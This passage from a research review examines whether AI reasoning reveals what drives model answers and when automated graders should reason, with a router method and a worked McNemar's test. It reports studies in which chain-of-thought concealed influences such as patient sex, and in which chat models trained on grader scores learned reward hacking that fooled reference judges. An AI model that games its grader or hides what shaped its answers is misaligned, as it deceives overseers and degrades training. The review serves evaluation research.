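The analysis covers only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, but the reasoning almost never used it. Adding the patient's sex only after the model had settled on a diagnosis produced about 7% of the full effect. So most of the influence must have passed through the written reasoning, even though it wasn't visible there.

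Bürger and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a chain of thought will reliably reveal a factor only if the model needs a series of steps devoted mainly to that factor. If they are right, even a long, careful assessment of an essay could fail to show the effect of the author's supposed status, because taking status into account requires no steps of its own.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that imperfect reasons still reveal a lot, because a monitor only needs text that helps predict what the model is doing, not a complete account of what happened inside it. Some of the models in Young's tests acknowledged nearly 90% of the hints that had changed their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers misses many of them. The search can overcount, though, because a model may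 repeat a hint without saying that it relied on it.

How much the reasoning adds seems to depend on the task. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna judge whether answers to their political and ethical questions had been tailored to the user. Given the question, the answer and the reasoning, it achieved an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning raised the AUC by less than 0.02, with no clear gain when the signs of the user's views came from a tool such as an email search. Answers that matched the user's views by coincidence may have lowered these scores, since there was no tailoring to detect.

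For judgments of taste and value, an overseer will often learn more by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the author's supposed age, and checking whether the verdict changes than by reading the model's explanation. This test showed that the graders relied on labels, which their explanations had not revealed.

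## When an automated grader should reason

A team setting up an automated grader has to decide whether the grader should reason before each verdict. Reasoning takes more compute, and it improves some judgments while leaving others unchanged or worse. The decision also depends on how the team will use the verdicts. When the grader only compares finished models, each mistake affects one comparison, but a model trained on the verdicts can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

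### The same graders with thinking on and off

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, had three sizes of Qwen3 choose the better of two replies, with thinking on and with thinking off. They used three benchmarks, JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which cover mathematics, code, knowledge, safety, chat and instruction following. These are their overall figures:

| Grader | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used with thinking on |
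|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6 times as many |

The largest gains came in mathematics and code, and they also took the fewest tokens. Grading on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of cases. Nearly half the pairs in RewardBench involve mathematics or code, so a team whose grader mostly reads ordinary chat should expect less improvement than the table shows.

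Zhang and colleagues used the models with no extra training in judging. RM-R1, which had that training, improved on safety, so their weak results on safety may not hold for a specialized grader.

The thinking-off condition still included some reasoning, because its prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict. The thinking-on prompt asked for an explanation of any length. The experiment therefore compares a little reasoning with a lot. It did not test a grader that replied with a single letter, which might have done better or worse than either. Most of the labels also rest on correctness, safety or following instructions, so the results provide little evidence about matters of taste.

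### Three examples

Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and describe three patterns. One is that reasoning helps when the grader has to check something. In one mathematics problem, the answer depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The count is eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 in that range and 49 contributes an extra factor. With thinking off, the grader chose a reply with the wrong count because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking on, the grader did the calculation and chose the correct reply.

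Reasoning is redundant when the difference between the replies is obvious. In one comparison, one reply attributed the red color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The grader chose iron oxide with and without reasoning, so the extra tokens made no difference to its choice.

Reasoning can also harm a grader's judgment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant considerations and give the example of a multiple-choice question about a medical examination. With thinking on, the grader focused on which tuning fork to use to test a patient's sense of vibration, chose the wrong option, and marked down the reply that had chosen the right one. It picked the better reply when thinking was off.

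The grader's reasons with thinking off were poor, though. It preferred the better medical reply largely because that reply was more detailed, which is also why it had preferred the wrong mathematical one. Reasoning may have done harm here less because it was irrelevant than because the grader's medical knowledge was limited. With thinking on, the grader tried to work out the answer, got it wrong, and graded both replies against its mistake.

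### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

If reasoning helps a grader in only some cases, limiting it to those cases can save money. Zhang and colleagues built a *router*, a small neural network that uses a numerical summary of the prompt and the two replies to select whether the grader reasons.

To train the router, they ran both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs, half general preferences and half mathematics and code. For each pair they recorded whether each mode chose the reply labelled as better and how many tokens it used. The router then learned to get as many verdicts right as possible while keeping average token use within a set limit.

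Suppose a grader has a probability *p*ᵣ of judging a case correctly with reasoning and *p*₀ without it, at costs *c*ᵣ and *c*₀. Apart from some randomness that helps the training along, the router should choose reasoning when

*p*ᵣ − *p*₀ > λ(*c*ᵣ − *c*₀)

The number λ is the minimum gain in accuracy that the router requires for each extra unit of computation. Training raises λ when the router exceeds its compute budget and lowers it when the router uses less than the budget allows. For example, suppose an answer takes 1 unit without reasoning and 6 with it, and λ is 0.02. Reasoning then has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 0.10 (5 extra units × 0.02). The router should therefore use reasoning on a mathematics problem where it would raise that chance from 0.60 to 0.85, but not on a chat comparison where it would raise it from 0.80 to 0.83.

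A router can go wrong when the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained on. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as not reasoning on the training data but 4.7 times as much on the test data, so a router that stayed just within budget in training could overspend in testing. To prepare the router for unfavorable data, they give more weight during training to cases it gets wrong. At the strength they used for their main tests, a wrong case counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. Giving more weight to expensive cases as well kept spending within budget in their test but lowered accuracy.

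They tried the method on a second pair of graders, which were separate models rather than two modes of one model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged without long reasoning, and a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 judged with it.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the reasoning model | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Use it on randomly chosen cases | 73.0% | 2.4 |
| Router with a budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.1 |
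| Router with a budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Always use the reasoning model | 79.9% | 4.1 |

With a budget of 2, the router scored within a point of constant reasoning at half the cost. With a budget of 3, it scored slightly higher than constant reasoning. The router can beat constant reasoning only if the ordinary model is sometimes right where the reasoning model is wrong, and if the text contains some clue about when.

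A simpler method, asking the grader whether it needs to reason, failed because the Qwen3 models answered yes in more than 99% of cases, which saved almost no computation compared with always reasoning. Three routers from earlier research did much better, and the best came within about a point of Zhang and colleagues' router. Using a trained router seems to matter more than which one is used.

Routing will probably be harder for matters of taste. The router learns from cases in which one mode matched the label and the other did not. In mathematics, such a case shows that one mode made a mistake. But if readers split six to four over two stories, such a case may show only which readers happened to supply the label, leaving the router nothing stable to learn from.

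### When the grader trains another model

A grader can agree well with its standard on a fixed set of cases and still produce scores that are bad for training. A model trained on them may learn to raise its scores without doing the task better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied how reasoning affects this problem. They used a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It scored replies to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 graders on about 164,000 examples from these scores.

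The non-reasoning graders learned to output only a score, while the reasoning graders learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and scores and then went through reinforcement learning. If the judge's score was *s* and the grader's was *ŝ*, the reward was 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81, so a score that was off by three points still received a reward of 0.89. A reply without a valid score received −1.

Before this training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model agreed with the judge more closely when they reasoned. Afterward, the gap in agreement between reasoning and non-reasoning graders was much smaller. A team that looked only at agreement might have picked the non-reasoning grader to save money.

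Liu and colleagues then used the graders to train three small chat models, and had the reference judge score the models' replies to 1,000 new requests. When the graders didn't reason, the chat models' scores from their own grader kept rising while those from the reference judge began to fall. Chat models trained with reasoning graders reached very high scores from the reference judge. In one comparison, a reasoning grader with 4 billion parameters produced a chat model that the judge rated well, while training with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning grader led to severe reward hacking.

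But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring replies, they found that the chat models had learned to fool the judge. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several far stronger models.

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, were both models. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning graders lead to replies that gpt-oss-120b scores highly, but not that people would prefer those replies. A grader that has learned to reason like the reference judge may share its weaknesses. If so, a chat model that exploits the grader will also exploit the judge, which would explain both the high scores and the bad replies.

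Further tests fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning alone did not make the reasoning graders effective; they also needed to imitate the judge's reasoning. Giving non-reasoning graders a rubric written by the judge did not help them catch up. When the graders reasoned at greater length, the judge scored the resulting chat models higher.

Imitation may have worked here because these graders copied the reasoning of the same judge whose scores they had to predict. The LitBench story graders, for which imitation failed, had to predict upvotes from thousands of Reddit readers, and no comparable record exists of how those readers decided.

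A team that trains a model on a grader's scores should therefore have people rate samples of the model's output throughout training. Checking with another model is cheaper, but in this study the same trick fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

Model graders can also be consistent yet disagree with people when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all at high reasoning effort) rated the assessments. The models' ratings were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students'.

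The students and the model graders agreed more on averages than on individual answers. GPT-5.4 had worked from three different prompts, and both groups ranked the prompts in the same order for thoroughness. With 22 cases and three prompts, this could be luck, but it suggests that a grader may be useful for comparing systems even when its ratings of individual answers are unreliable. Raina and colleagues did not run the graders at lower reasoning effort, so we don't know whether reasoning affected how well they agreed with the students.

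### Judging research proposals

AI developers also want models to judge research ideas, which even experts often disagree about. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

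The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The rest scored between 41% and 59%, a range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues varied reasoning effort for most of the models. Between low and maximum effort, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Even at low effort, though, the prompt for comparing two proposals asked for a paragraph of reasons before the verdict. The study therefore includes no answers given without reasoning, so it cannot show whether some reasoning is better than none.

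The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when prompted to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when prompted for its own judgment. Fable 5 scored 60% with either prompt.

Some of the errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them, which is an easy criterion to state. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on this, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that they had relied on it anyway. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. People explaining their tastes also fall back on reasons that are easy to put into words, but without answers given directly for comparison, there is no way to tell whether writing the explanation contributed to the models' errors.

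The 77% figure also makes the human standard look more reliable than it is. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 final preferences. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk over their judgments and the models could not. A member of the team agreed that it would be more precise to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

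Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while the three GPT-5.6 models from July 2026 each scored 48%.

Baig and colleagues note that other studies measure research taste by outcomes, such as citations or experimental results. Predicting which experiment will work is a different skill from predicting which project a colleague will admire, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

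### Testing a grader of one's own

Published results may not carry over to a new model, rubric or group of users, so a team should test its own grader both ways. Reading the grader's explanations is no substitute, because they can leave out whatever swayed it. A sound test needs some preparation:

1. Collect cases like those the grader will meet, and have people whose opinions matter judge them. Give some cases to several people to find out how often they agree.
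2. Run the grader on every case with and without reasoning, using the same rubric. Check that the direct answers contain no reasoning and that the reasoned ones all reach a verdict.
3. If the cases are pairs, show each pair in both orders. If the grader gives scores, average over the possible scores, because the likeliest score alone can hide the harm from reasoning.

Suppose a company does this with 400 pairs of replies from its customer-service chatbot. The numbers here are invented.

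| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with a direct answer** | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| **Wrong with a direct answer** | 28 | 92 | 120 |
| **Total** | 268 | 132 | 400 |

Direct answers are right 70% of the time and reasoned answers 67%. To check whether the difference could be luck, the company can use *McNemar's test*, which is designed for paired results like these. The test excludes the 332 cases in which both modes were right or both were wrong, since those cases favor neither mode. In the remaining 68, only one mode was right. If the two modes were equally accurate, each should be right in about 34 of them.

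The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(40 − 28)² / (40 + 28) = 144 / 68 ≈ 2.1

By convention, the result has to exceed 3.84 to count as statistically significant. If the modes were equally good, a value that high would turn up about 5% of the time, and a value of 2.1 or more about 15% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that one mode is better or that they are equal. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1-point advantage for reasoning to a 7-point advantage for direct answers. If the true difference is 3 points, the company would need about 1,500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

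It may not need to. Direct answers are cheaper, so the company can reasonably use them unless reasoning shows a clear benefit.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% on TASTE amounts to about 11 pairs. It would pass McNemar's test only if no more than 31 pairs changed between right and wrong. Even then, the test would overstate the evidence, because it assumes independent cases and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

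The table also shows how much a router could gain. A perfect router would choose the right mode in all 68 cases where only one mode was right, giving 240 + 40 + 28 = 308 correct verdicts, or 77%. A real router will do worse. If it chose correctly in three quarters of those cases, accuracy would be about 73%.

Some of the 68 cases may also be noise. The company can check by running the direct mode twice with nothing changed. If 50 cases switch between right and wrong, most of the apparent room for improvement is random variation, which a router cannot predict.

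An overall result close to zero can also conceal real differences between types of case. Suppose the company had decided in advance to separate pairs that depend on a calculation, such as a refund, from all the others:

| Type of case | Only the direct answer right | Only the reasoned answer right | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a calculation | 4 | 16 | 7.2 |
| All others | 36 | 12 | 12.0 |

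Both results are well above 3.84. Reasoning helps with the calculations and hurts elsewhere, and the two effects largely cancel out in the total. A rule to reason only about calculations would get 240 + 16 + 36 = 292 cases right, or 73%, without a trained router. The company should test the rule on new cases before relying on it. It should also be suspicious of any split it thought of only after seeing the results, because 400 cases can be divided in so many ways that some splits will look impressive by luck.
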